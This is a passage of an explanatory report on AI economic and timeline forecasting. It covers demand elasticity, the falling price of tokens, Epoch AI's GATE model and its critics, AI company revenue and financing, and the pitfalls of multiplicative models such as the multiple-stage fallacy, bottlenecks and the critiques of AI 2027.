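With an elasticity of 0.5, the training budget falls by two-thirds, but each dollar buys ten times as much computation, so the next run is still 3.2 times larger. With an elasticity of 1.5, the budget also grows. If prices fall because of a price war while computation costs as much as before, the size of the next run changes only in proportion to customers' spending, so at an elasticity of 0.5 it would shrink by two-thirds.

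Price-performance and willingness to spend are positively correlated when the elasticity of demand is above 1, and negatively correlated when it is below 1. A modeller who treats them as independent is in effect assuming an elasticity of exactly 1. If price-performance in 2030 is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, the size of the training run that revenue can pay for is uncertain by a factor of 3.2 at an elasticity of 0.5, and by a factor of 32 at 1.5.

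Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from records of Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers buy access to many companies' models. Their preliminary short-run estimates are just above 1. At 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise total spending by only 26%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, instead calls overall demand inelastic, which means an elasticity below 1. (A *token* is the unit in which language models read and write text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

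Both studies discuss the *Jevons paradox*, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *State of AI* finds some evidence of it, because people used certain very cheap models for so many more tasks that total token use rose. But token use rises as prices fall whenever elasticity is above zero, while customers spend more money only if it is above 1.

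Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a "classic Jevons Paradox" in which computing gets cheaper but use grows even faster. Rising total spending isn't enough to show that lower prices caused this growth, because the models also improved over the same period and customers might have spent more even if prices had stayed the same.

The feedback between cost and adoption depends on how the whole market responds to prices over several years, which is harder to measure than the short-run response to one developer's price. When one developer cuts its price, some of its new customers come from rivals, so the elasticity of demand is higher for a single model than for the market. Short-run estimates understate the long-run elasticity because they leave out firms that will reorganise their work around cheap AI in a year or two. A modeller therefore has reason to try elasticities both above and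 below 1.

### What users pay

Wider adoption lowers the cost per use of a model even when the training cost stays the same, because the developer can spread the training cost over more tokens. A developer that spends $500 million on a training run and sells a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens has to earn 50 cents per million tokens, on top of its running costs, to get the money back. If it sells ten times as many, it needs only 5 cents per million.

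AI developers may also charge less than they could. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers a simple price per token, with no volume discounts. Its theory suggests that companies price this way when they put growth ahead of short-term profit. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion, even in projections that Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, describes as optimistic. On those unaudited figures, its expenses would be more than twice its revenue.

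Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper depend on whether prices are weighted by use. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. That median covers the models on offer, regardless of how much they are used. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab abstract for a talk by Fradkin on research with Demirer, reports that prices weighted by use stayed relatively flat. This could happen if buyers kept moving to better models as the old ones became cheaper.

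*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the best models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The Toulouse article's figure for models as capable as GPT-4, a fall of about 90% in 16 months, is equivalent to a factor of 5.6 a year. But *The Price of Progress* also found that the cost of running each year's frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and produced longer reasoning.

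The right price to use in an impact forecast therefore depends on the task. A firm that wants to sort invoices, which last year's models could already do, benefits from the rapid fall in prices, but one that wants an agent to carry out a week of programming may need the newest model, and the firm's costs can rise. Two firms can also pay very different amounts for the same ability in the same month. Demirer and colleagues report that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence.

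Impact models need the cost of a completed task. If the price per token halves but a new model generates three times as many tokens while reasoning, the task costs 50% more. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates this cost by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, then adjusting statistically for quality. Its main estimate is a yearly fall of 0.48 on a log scale, with an interval from a fall of 1.45 to a rise of 0.62. If these are natural logs, as is usual for such indexes, the interval runs from a 77% fall to an 86% rise.

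Much of this uncertainty comes from the token counts, which were measured in July and August 2026. The study also applies them to earlier months, so two-thirds of its observations use counts measured after the month they describe. The price data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest for their ability at some point in the period. For now, nobody can tell from this index whether completed tasks are getting cheaper.

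### How GATE calculates the loop

In Davidson's model, AI speeds up AI research. In Epoch AI's *GATE*, AI raises the output that pays for the next round of investment.

The first of *GATE*'s three modules turns money into effective compute. Society can buy chips, pay for research on better chips, or pay for research on better software. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only new purchases:

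**change in effective compute = software gains on the whole stock − depreciation + newly bought chips**

Chips depreciate by about 30% a year. Faster expansion costs disproportionately more, because factories and specialised equipment take years to build. Computation also has an absolute limit of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on how much heat the Earth could get rid of if computers used 1% of the solar energy reaching it.

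The second module converts effective compute into automation. The automated share of tasks stays constant until the largest training run passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. If the threshold is 10²⁸ FLOP and full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, a run of 10³² FLOP automates half of the tasks that remained at the start. Extra inference compute can partly replace training. In one of the paper's examples, 100 times as much inference compute lets a model do tasks that would otherwise need a training run ten times larger. "Digital workers" run on the compute left over from training, and each matches a human worker's output on an automated task.

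The third module calculates the world's output from human and digital workers, buildings, machines and land. Its most important setting is how easily one task can substitute for another. Tasks in *GATE* are complements, so those that still need people limit how much the others can add to output, which economists call a *Baumol effect*.

Suppose AI does 30% of all tasks in unlimited quantity, at the default degree of substitution. Under the equations, the economy's total labour input can then reach at most 2.5 times its original level if all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and 1.7 times if none of them can. Once AI does 90% of tasks, the two limits are about 345 and 35 times. Workers' inability to move therefore removes about half of the possible gain when AI does 30% of tasks and nine-tenths when it does 90%.

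*GATE* assumes that a single hypothetical planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and other capital to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time. The planner also splits computation between training and use. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid guessing how competitive the AI market will be. *GATE* has no adoption lag, because the planner uses AI as soon as doing so is worth the computation. Because nobody in the model buys or sells AI, it also has no price that a forecaster could compare with a real one.

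### What GATE predicts

With the default settings, *GATE* immediately assigns about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. The model's planner spends this before AI produces much because it foresees the gain from automating almost everything. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, two of the model's creators, Potlogea and Ho (2025), later put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. They compare this with the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn in a year. In the model, world output then grows by 23% in 2027.

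AI that can do only 30% of tasks may raise yearly growth above 20%. Reaching 30% growth, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, takes AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the 2027 figure extremely unlikely. They use three optional additions to make the model less extreme.

One is an *R&D wedge*, which lowers the return the planner sees on research, because real companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. Another makes the planner uncertain whether AI will ever get past a certain level of automation. The last keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks.

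The wedge alone barely changes investment in the first year. When the planner also thinks there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30%, investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still more than twenty times the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies will invest in 2026, according to Axios. With all three additions, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

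Potlogea and Ho conclude that large accelerations in growth happen more easily than they had expected. But every version of their model assumes that enough computation eventually automates every task. The uncertainty addition makes the planner doubt this assumption, but it remains true in the model. The result is therefore robust to obstacles that slow full automation, but provides little evidence about whether the economy will get there.

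The gap between actual and modelled investment has more than one explanation. Potlogea and Ho take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also list reasons investors might hold back, including future taxes and regulation, and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways investors can see. A forecaster who used *GATE*'s investment figure in a timeline model would be assuming that these reasons don't matter.

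### What economists made of it

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised *GATE* for distinguishing software improvements from hardware improvements, which he had not seen in earlier work. His main criticism was that the model holds constant how well human and AI work fit together. An AI that helps an experienced employee today may later supervise or replace that employee, and he thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold under such changes. He also asked for a clearer account of why larger models should be cheaper to run on hard tasks, given that they usually have the highest price per token. The reason might be that they need fewer tokens, but *The Price of Intelligence* could not yet measure token use well.

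Golub suggested studying taxes and subsidies that move investment away from the planner's choice. He was also less sure than Potlogea and Ho that developers do too little research, because developers would bear little of the harm if AI made weapons easier to obtain or destabilised politics.

In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the paper. (Fradkin later co-wrote the study that put the elasticity just above 1.) Benzell thought that for this to happen, AGI would have to arrive at once and take over nearly all the work that people can do remotely within two years. He estimated that such work makes up about a quarter of all work.

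They then widened or narrowed the range of compute over which automation takes place, which moved the surge in growth by a year, though Fradkin said nobody has a clue what the right value is. Benzell entered the most pessimistic compute requirement the website allows, 10⁴¹ FLOP, and still got 10% growth in 2030. Users who think AI will have only modest economic effects cannot enter that view, so the spread of the website's results understates the range of reasonable opinion.

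Some objections to *GATE* would make its forecast slower and others faster. Benzell would divide the computation for training by five, because competing companies train similar models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that delays the forecast by only one year. The need to build robots and new factories might cause a longer delay, which *GATE* misses because it treats physical and office work alike. The forecast would be faster if the model let AI help invent other technologies and improve existing machines.

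Benzell's most practical suggestion was to let users set the saving rate themselves. The planner's preferences determine how much the world invests, and he found this an unrealistic and confusing way to set such an influential number. With a separate setting, users could see how much of the explosive growth comes from AI's abilities and how much from the willingness to give up a fifth of current output.

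Potlogea and Ho point out that some AI researchers consider the model too conservative, and argue that confident sceptics and confident believers are both probably mistaken. Criticism from both sides is weak evidence for a middle position, because one of the model's omissions may have a much larger effect than the others. A better reason for their moderate confidence is that nobody has tested a model like this against a real economy with advanced AI. The numerical solution can also fail, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether it persists.

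### Revenue as evidence

AI companies' revenue is a more direct sign of how the loop is working, though most of the figures are unaudited and many come from anonymous sources. The figures are usually *run rates*, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. According to You and Bye, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

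When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If the platform kept $20 of every $100, Anthropic would report 25% more revenue than OpenAI for the same sale. This difference affects comparisons between the companies more than it affects each company's growth rate, unless the share of sales made through cloud platforms changes.

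Extrapolation has done well so far. In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in revenue by the middle of the year if recent trends held. Epoch called this an aggressive way to forecast, and press reports said both companies expected slower growth. Anthropic's reported run rate was more than $47 billion by May, while OpenAI's reached just over $40 billion in August. Different accounting may explain some of the lead, but the extrapolation was closer than the companies' own expectations.

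Compute spending has grown quickly too, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown even faster. Its reported revenue run rate was $65 billion a year at the end of July, while its compute spending was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. In 2025, investors had to cover more than half of its expenses. If the reports are right, customers could now cover its entire compute bill, although the company also has to pay staff and cloud platforms take their share.

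You and Bye mention a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a model that relates AI companies' revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. The proposal is attractive because revenue figures come out every few months, whereas nobody has measured the share of research that AI can automate, which Crox's forecast depended on.

Revenue can grow either because models improve or because more people use existing models. Suppose revenue triples in a year, with better models accounting for a factor of 2 and wider use for a factor of 1.5. Only the factor of 2 is evidence of when AI will automate research, and company accounts do not separate the two. You and Bye think that coding agents may have passed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in the year after ChatGPT's launch, and then growth slowed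 to threefold. A timeline fitted to the tenfold year would have predicted automated research much too early.

They also show that very fast growth can't last long. If the industry's revenue tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, though they don't forecast this. Within that time, either growth will slow or AI will have changed the whole economy, so each further year of tripling is evidence about which will happen.

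### What loosens the loop

Outside finance lets a developer buy computing before its customers have paid for it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing programme in November 2025, when its annual revenue run rate was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the programme, much of which lenders arranged before revenue rose sharply. About $35 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips and $15 billion for data centres.

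Lenders accepted this partly because suppliers agreed to share the risk. Broadcom, which benefits when Google deploys more of these chips, backs $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. A $24 billion part with this guarantee pays 5.75% interest, while the part without it pays 8.5%. The guarantee is worth at most $660 million a year on the $24 billion, because some of the difference in rates reflects the guaranteed lenders' right to be repaid first.

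In the short run, this financing weakens the correlation between revenue and computing, because chips that have already been financed still arrive in a bad year for sales. But the lenders expect to be repaid from future revenue. If that revenue falls far short, Anthropic could lose its ability to borrow just as Broadcom and Google have to cover its payments, and other developers would probably find it harder to get loans too. A modeller who relied on the correlation from good years would then underestimate how closely revenue and computing move together in a crisis.

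Shortages, by contrast, can make high use and high prices occur together, the opposite of what a forecaster would expect if AI spread because it was cheap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world can supply grows 3 to 4 times a year, while demand grows about 10 times. If supply grows 3.5 times in a year, either sellers must ration AI or prices must rise until use is 2.9 times lower than customers would otherwise choose. Prices would have to be 2.6 times higher if the elasticity is 1.1, and about 8 times higher if it is 0.5.

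A shortage also makes adoption compete with training, because a developer can use many of the same chips to serve customers or to train models. Strong sales can therefore leave less computing for this year's training run, even though they raise the next year's budget. Better software eases the conflict. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

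Spending more may not relieve a shortage quickly. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, according to Epoch AI's page on AI finances, so doubling its price would raise component costs by 63%. A lack of electricity can also delay the opening of a finished data centre. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so the developer spends nearly all the money before earning any revenue. If the power connection arrives a year late, the developer loses sales and training time and still owes interest.

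Leading developers also cannot indefinitely increase their computing power faster than the total supply grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, more slowly than Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, which leaves room for the leading developers to take a larger share. Once they have most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total, however much revenue they earn.

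Safety pauses can either slow adoption or increase it. If a developer delays a release because its safeguards are inadequate, it delays both the new capability and the sales it would have brought. If the developer pauses only its training runs, it can use the idle chips to serve customers, so adoption may rise while capability stays the same. When only one company pauses, its customers may simply switch to a rival, which they can't do if the whole industry pauses.

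A modeller can include such a shared shock directly. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an industry-wide pause on new releases, and that the pause would make both capability and adoption miss their 2030 targets. If nothing else could cause a miss, the chance of missing both targets is 20%. Separate forecasts of capability and adoption would each correctly give a 20% chance of a miss, but a simulation that drew the two independently would give a 4% chance of missing both.

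## When does a multiplicative model mislead?

In the example of an industry-wide pause, treating the two forecasts as independent understated the chance that both would be wrong by a factor of five. With more factors, the error can be much larger. Few people can judge whether an event in the 2030s has an 80% or a 95% chance of happening, but multiplying ten stages gives an 11% chance of success if each is set at 80% and a 60% chance if each is set at 95%.

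### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name *multiple-stage fallacy* to a way of making almost anything look unlikely, which is to list many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply. The rule for multiplying is sound:

**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)**

The errors in a multiplicative model come from the probabilities people put into it. According to Yudkowsky, whom jefftk (2016) quotes and answers in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, people tend to judge each stage by their present view of the world. The formula requires the probability they would give after seeing every earlier stage succeed.

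Suppose AI research is in either good or bad shape, with even odds. In good shape, each of ten stages has a 98% chance of success, and in bad shape, 62%. Averaged over the two cases, each stage has an 80% chance, and multiplying the ten averages gives 11%. But the chance that all ten succeed is 41%, nearly all of it from the good case. If nine stages have succeeded, research is almost certainly in good shape, and the tenth has a 97% chance.

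Yudkowsky doubts that people can revise their estimates for later stages far enough just by imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage would give Trump less than a 2% chance of winning it. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages without imagining how much Trump's early victories would change Silver's own view.

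People also avoid extreme probabilities. If the right probability for each of ten stages is 99% but a cautious forecaster assigns 90%, the product falls from 90% to 35%. A sceptic can lower the product further by splitting the stages more finely. Any list of required stages also leaves out other routes to the same result.

Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing a body in the hope of reviving it later) would work. jefftk replies that he had used conditional probabilities and saw no other route to success worth including. He adds that businesses routinely multiply estimates for each stage to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and that this works much better than a single guess. But those businesses can count how many people pass each stage and observe the final result thousands of times, while nobody has such counts for AGI.

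Listing alternative routes to an outcome can just as easily push its estimated probability too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the chance may be hardly more than 10%.

### Transformative AGI by 2043

The best-known staged forecast about AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This is much harder to achieve than AI that matches people only at great expense or only at office work.

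| Event needed by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
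| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of a multiple-stage fallacy. They acknowledged that any framework with ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low product, but said they had used conditional probabilities throughout. For example, they gave the expansion of chip production a 46% probability because they assumed a world already close to AGI, and would have given it a far lower one otherwise.

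Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that several of the stages are not separate requirements, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips and more chips can make up for poor algorithms. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean by multiplying the chances that each quantity is above its own mean. Multiplying one half five times gives about 3%, but the correct answer is 50%.

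Suppose AGI needs a gain of nine orders of magnitude, and a modeller expects about three each from algorithms, chip prices and spending. If the errors are independent and symmetrical, the chance that every source supplies at least three is one in eight, but the chance that together they supply at least nine is one in two. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used conditional probabilities. That does not answer the objection, because even correct conditional probabilities give the chance that all three sources reach their targets, while AGI depends only on the total.

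Sanders had a better answer to Christiano's criticism of the estimate for AGI's running cost. He and Allyn-Feuer had averaged over a very wide range of compute requirements, including some far below their estimate for the human brain. Christiano accepted that this criticism had been partly unfair, but he still could not tell what the separate 60% probability for algorithms meant if the cost estimate already accounted for their efficiency.

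Critics also noted that the list includes five kinds of event that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. One commenter proposed three: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting a delayed world back on schedule, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called this very reasonable and agreed that including such events gives much higher estimates.

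The 14% also depends heavily on guesswork, because it is almost entirely the chance that at least one of three events happens, and the probability of each is a guess. If each had a 1% chance, the total would be about 3%. The commenter also conceded that if the paper is right about the first five stages, a world that misses the target will often miss it by decades, so an investment boom would rarely be enough to meet it.

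Conditioning on earlier success also proved difficult in practice. The 70% estimate for war rests largely on the danger to Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Taiwan would matter less if the world had already expanded chip production massively, as the fifth stage requires. Sanders replied that the estimate may have relied too much on where factories are today.

Removing all five derailments would raise the product only to 1.1%, so whether the forecast is near 1% or far above it depends on the first five stages. Much of the remaining improbability comes from the deadline. The paper gives 41% for 2100, and Sanders guessed about 3% for 2053. So even if every estimate is right, 0.4% is the probability of transformative AGI within twenty years, not the probability that it is possible at all.

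### When one step limits the rest

Requirements that really are separate cause a different problem. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a job and leaves the other 20% to people. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)**

At *s* = 10, a job that took 100 hours takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, so it runs 3.6 times faster. At *s* = 100, it takes 20.8 hours and runs 4.8 times faster. No improvement in the AI can make it more than 5 times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

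| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A modeller who sees a large gain when AI goes from 2 to 10 times faster may expect another from the next tenfold improvement. In the middle row, where the share is 80%, that improvement adds only a third. Raising the share to 95% then matters far more than making the AI faster.

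The economist Charles Jones studies the same effect in whole economies. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011), he argued that a problem at one point in a production chain can greatly reduce output when other inputs cannot replace what is missing. Electricity failures, for instance, can idle an otherwise modern factory. This dependence also limits gains. If an economy needs all its activities in fixed proportions and one that takes 2% of spending becomes free, output rises by only about 2%. His later work with Tonetti applies the idea to automation, and *GATE* produces a similar limit through its Baumol effect.

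For AI timelines, the main dispute is whether a shortage of computing would hold back research after AI had replaced the researchers. Sanders argued that it would. If AI did half the work at a company of 400, the company would have the equivalent of 800 employees, which he did not consider path-breaking. Even if labour became free, the company would have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

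The size of the effect depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Take a laboratory that splits its spending evenly between researchers and computing:

| Research labour | If computing is a strict limit | If thinking is a poor substitute | If it is a fairly good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 | 2.0 | 32 |

(The figures show how many times faster research becomes. The last two columns use elasticities of substitution of one half and one.)

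The three assumptions give fairly similar results when labour increases fourfold, but their results differ by a factor of 32 when it increases a thousandfold. The larger increase is the one that matters for an explosion in AI research, but evidence from today's laboratories is mostly about modest changes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data from four AI developers. One implies that labour and computing can replace each other, while the other, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, implies that they cannot.

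The best reply to bottleneck arguments is that the slow part of a job need not stay slow. AI may learn to do it, or a company may reorganise the work to need less of it. A commenter who debated Sanders pointed out that an AI as capable and as expensive as a human researcher would still be an advantage, because it could work around the clock and a company could copy it. A model that holds the remaining 20% constant for decades is therefore as doubtful as one that ignores it.

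### A formula that fixes the date

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. It draws on a timeline model by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, which estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model's code and equations.

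One of the model's two methods starts from the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes and calculated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that threshold at a month and a half of work, and Lifland at ten years.

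They gave roughly 40% to 45% of the weight to growth that is faster than exponential. In this version the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before:

**4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months**

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point wherever it started and whatever threshold the modeller chose. Counting 167 working hours in a month, the two growth assumptions give these waiting times:

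| Starting horizon | Threshold | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 17 years | 3.7 years |

titotal reports that when a Reddit user ran the full simulation with an absurd starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Peter Johnson, another critic, argued that the accelerating runs largely determine the median under ordinary settings. In those runs, the length of the first doubling and the 10% matter far more than current ability. With 5% instead of 10%, the infinite point would come after 90 months, but the original model treated the 10% as fixed.

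Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons to expect acceleration. For people, going from month-long to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and METR had found faster growth in 2024 and 2025 than over the longer record. titotal replied that these reasons support some acceleration, but not this particular curve. He fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted closely, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

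The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, and it applies this speedup to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. titotal ran the speedup equation backwards in time and found that it implied research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3% to 30%. Johnson added that the projected trends did not respond to any shortage of chips for experiments, which is another example of the bottleneck problem.

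Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, which starts from a test of research engineering and adds estimated delays for further obstacles. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores on the test, but titotal found that their simulation instead used dates they had entered themselves for when AI would master the test. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates. titotal had first called the write-up false on a related point, but corrected himself after finding the dates in one of its tables.

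Lifland replied to Johnson that the medians did respond to the starting horizon, ranging from 2027 to 2035. He accepted that the model gave unreasonable results for very low starting values. If AI were that weak, he said, he would have given acceleration a much lower probability, so the settings made sense only for current systems. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it also means that readers cannot use the formula to tell how much current ability matters, because the forecasters had already taken it into account when they chose the curve.

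Lifland also defended the exercise as a whole, arguing that anyone who forecasts AGI has to estimate some important quantities by intuition, and that publishing a model at least lets others see those estimates. More careful work would have taken much longer and, in his view, would not have changed the conclusion that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Johnson disagreed. He thought any neutral forecaster who had tested the two accelerating assumptions would have had to present those tests as the main result.

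Lifland revised the model to use a range instead of a fixed 10%, let acceleration begin later in some runs and represent research labour in more detail. His median forecast for the superhuman coder became 2030, about two years later than before. titotal welcomed the range but found the curve no better justified. The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025.

New data have not settled which curve is right. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon for 50% success had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A one-time increase in the growth rate would explain this as well as continuing acceleration would. From an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the steady curve reaches 1.6 hours after one year and the accelerating curve reaches 1.9 hours. After three years, they reach 64 hours and about five working years. METR said in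 May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so its tests can't reliably measure the horizons at which the curves differ most.

Checking the scenario's events does not test the formula either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project judged its description of useful but unreliable AI agents to be broadly accurate, and found the race between American developers closer than it had predicted. A forecaster using any of the curves could have got either prediction right or wrong.

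### Factors that overlap or do not match

Johnson also accused Lifland and Jurkovic of counting the same evidence twice. If AI was already speeding up research, as one part of the model assumes, that could explain the faster growth METR had seen. In that case, the growth would not justify adding a second source of acceleration. Lifland saw the two as separate processes, which they may be, but each would need its own evidence.

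Inputs can overlap in the same way. Suppose the price of using AI at a fixed level of ability falls fivefold a year, the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*. A modeller treats this as the rate of algorithmic progress and multiplies it by Epoch AI's figure for chips, whose performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, to get a 7.5-fold annual fall in price. But the fivefold fall already includes the effect of cheaper computing, so the total is still fivefold. Algorithms account for at most a 3.4-fold fall, and less if companies also accepted lower profits. Over five years, the double count inflates the forecast by a factor of 7.

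Mismatched definitions are harder to spot because each number may be accurate. Multiplying the 22% of US firms that use AI by 40% of tasks exposed and a 20% saving per task gives a gain of 1.8%. If those firms use AI for only a fifth of their exposed tasks, the gain is 0.35%. Counting firms also biases the estimate downward, because it gives too little weight to large firms, which use AI more.

A modeller can find such errors by writing every factor as a fraction and checking that the terms cancel:

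**(exposed work ÷ all work) × (work done with AI ÷ exposed work) × (saving ÷ work done with AI) = saving ÷ all work**

The survey figure for hours replaces the first two fractions in this chain, while the share of firms that use AI does not fit anywhere in it. If AI assists 6.3% of work hours and saves 20% of the time in them, the gain is 1.3%. Multiplying by exposure again would count exposure twice and cut the gain to 0.5%, because work that people already do with AI is exposed by definition.

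Modellers sometimes have to use a number whose definition does not match the one their model needs. They can then add a factor that converts one definition to the other, such as the share of exposed tasks for which an adopting firm actually uses AI. This factor may be little more than a guess, and it widens the final range. Including it is still better than leaving it out, which amounts to assuming it is exactly 100%.

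### When multiplication works

Epoch AI's estimate of what GPT-4.5 cost to train is a good use of multiplication. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price of a chip-hour gives the cost in dollars, without double-counting or omitting anything. No factor is close to a limit that would stop the others from mattering. The errors in the factors have mostly separate causes, so the range for the product is only about a factor of two either way. The estimate also needs no growth rate, because the training run has already happened.

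A multiplicative model is more likely to mislead as the forecast gets longer. A two-year projection of training cost depends on a growth rate, but the record is several times longer than the forecast. If the projection runs for twenty years, it is longer than the record, and error in the growth rate becomes the main source of uncertainty. Spending and adoption also influence each other by then, so the modeller has to sample them jointly in a simulation. Some limit will probably bind over such a period, such as the supply of chips, the length of a training run or the work that AI cannot do, so the modeller needs a formula in which a shortage of one input can limit the effect of the others.

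A probability forecast should multiply the probabilities of its stages only if failure at any one stage would rule out the result. If failure at a stage only makes the result harder to reach, that stage should be counted in a sum of advantages and obstacles, as Christiano argued, with the result occurring if the total passes a threshold.

### Decomposition or intuition?

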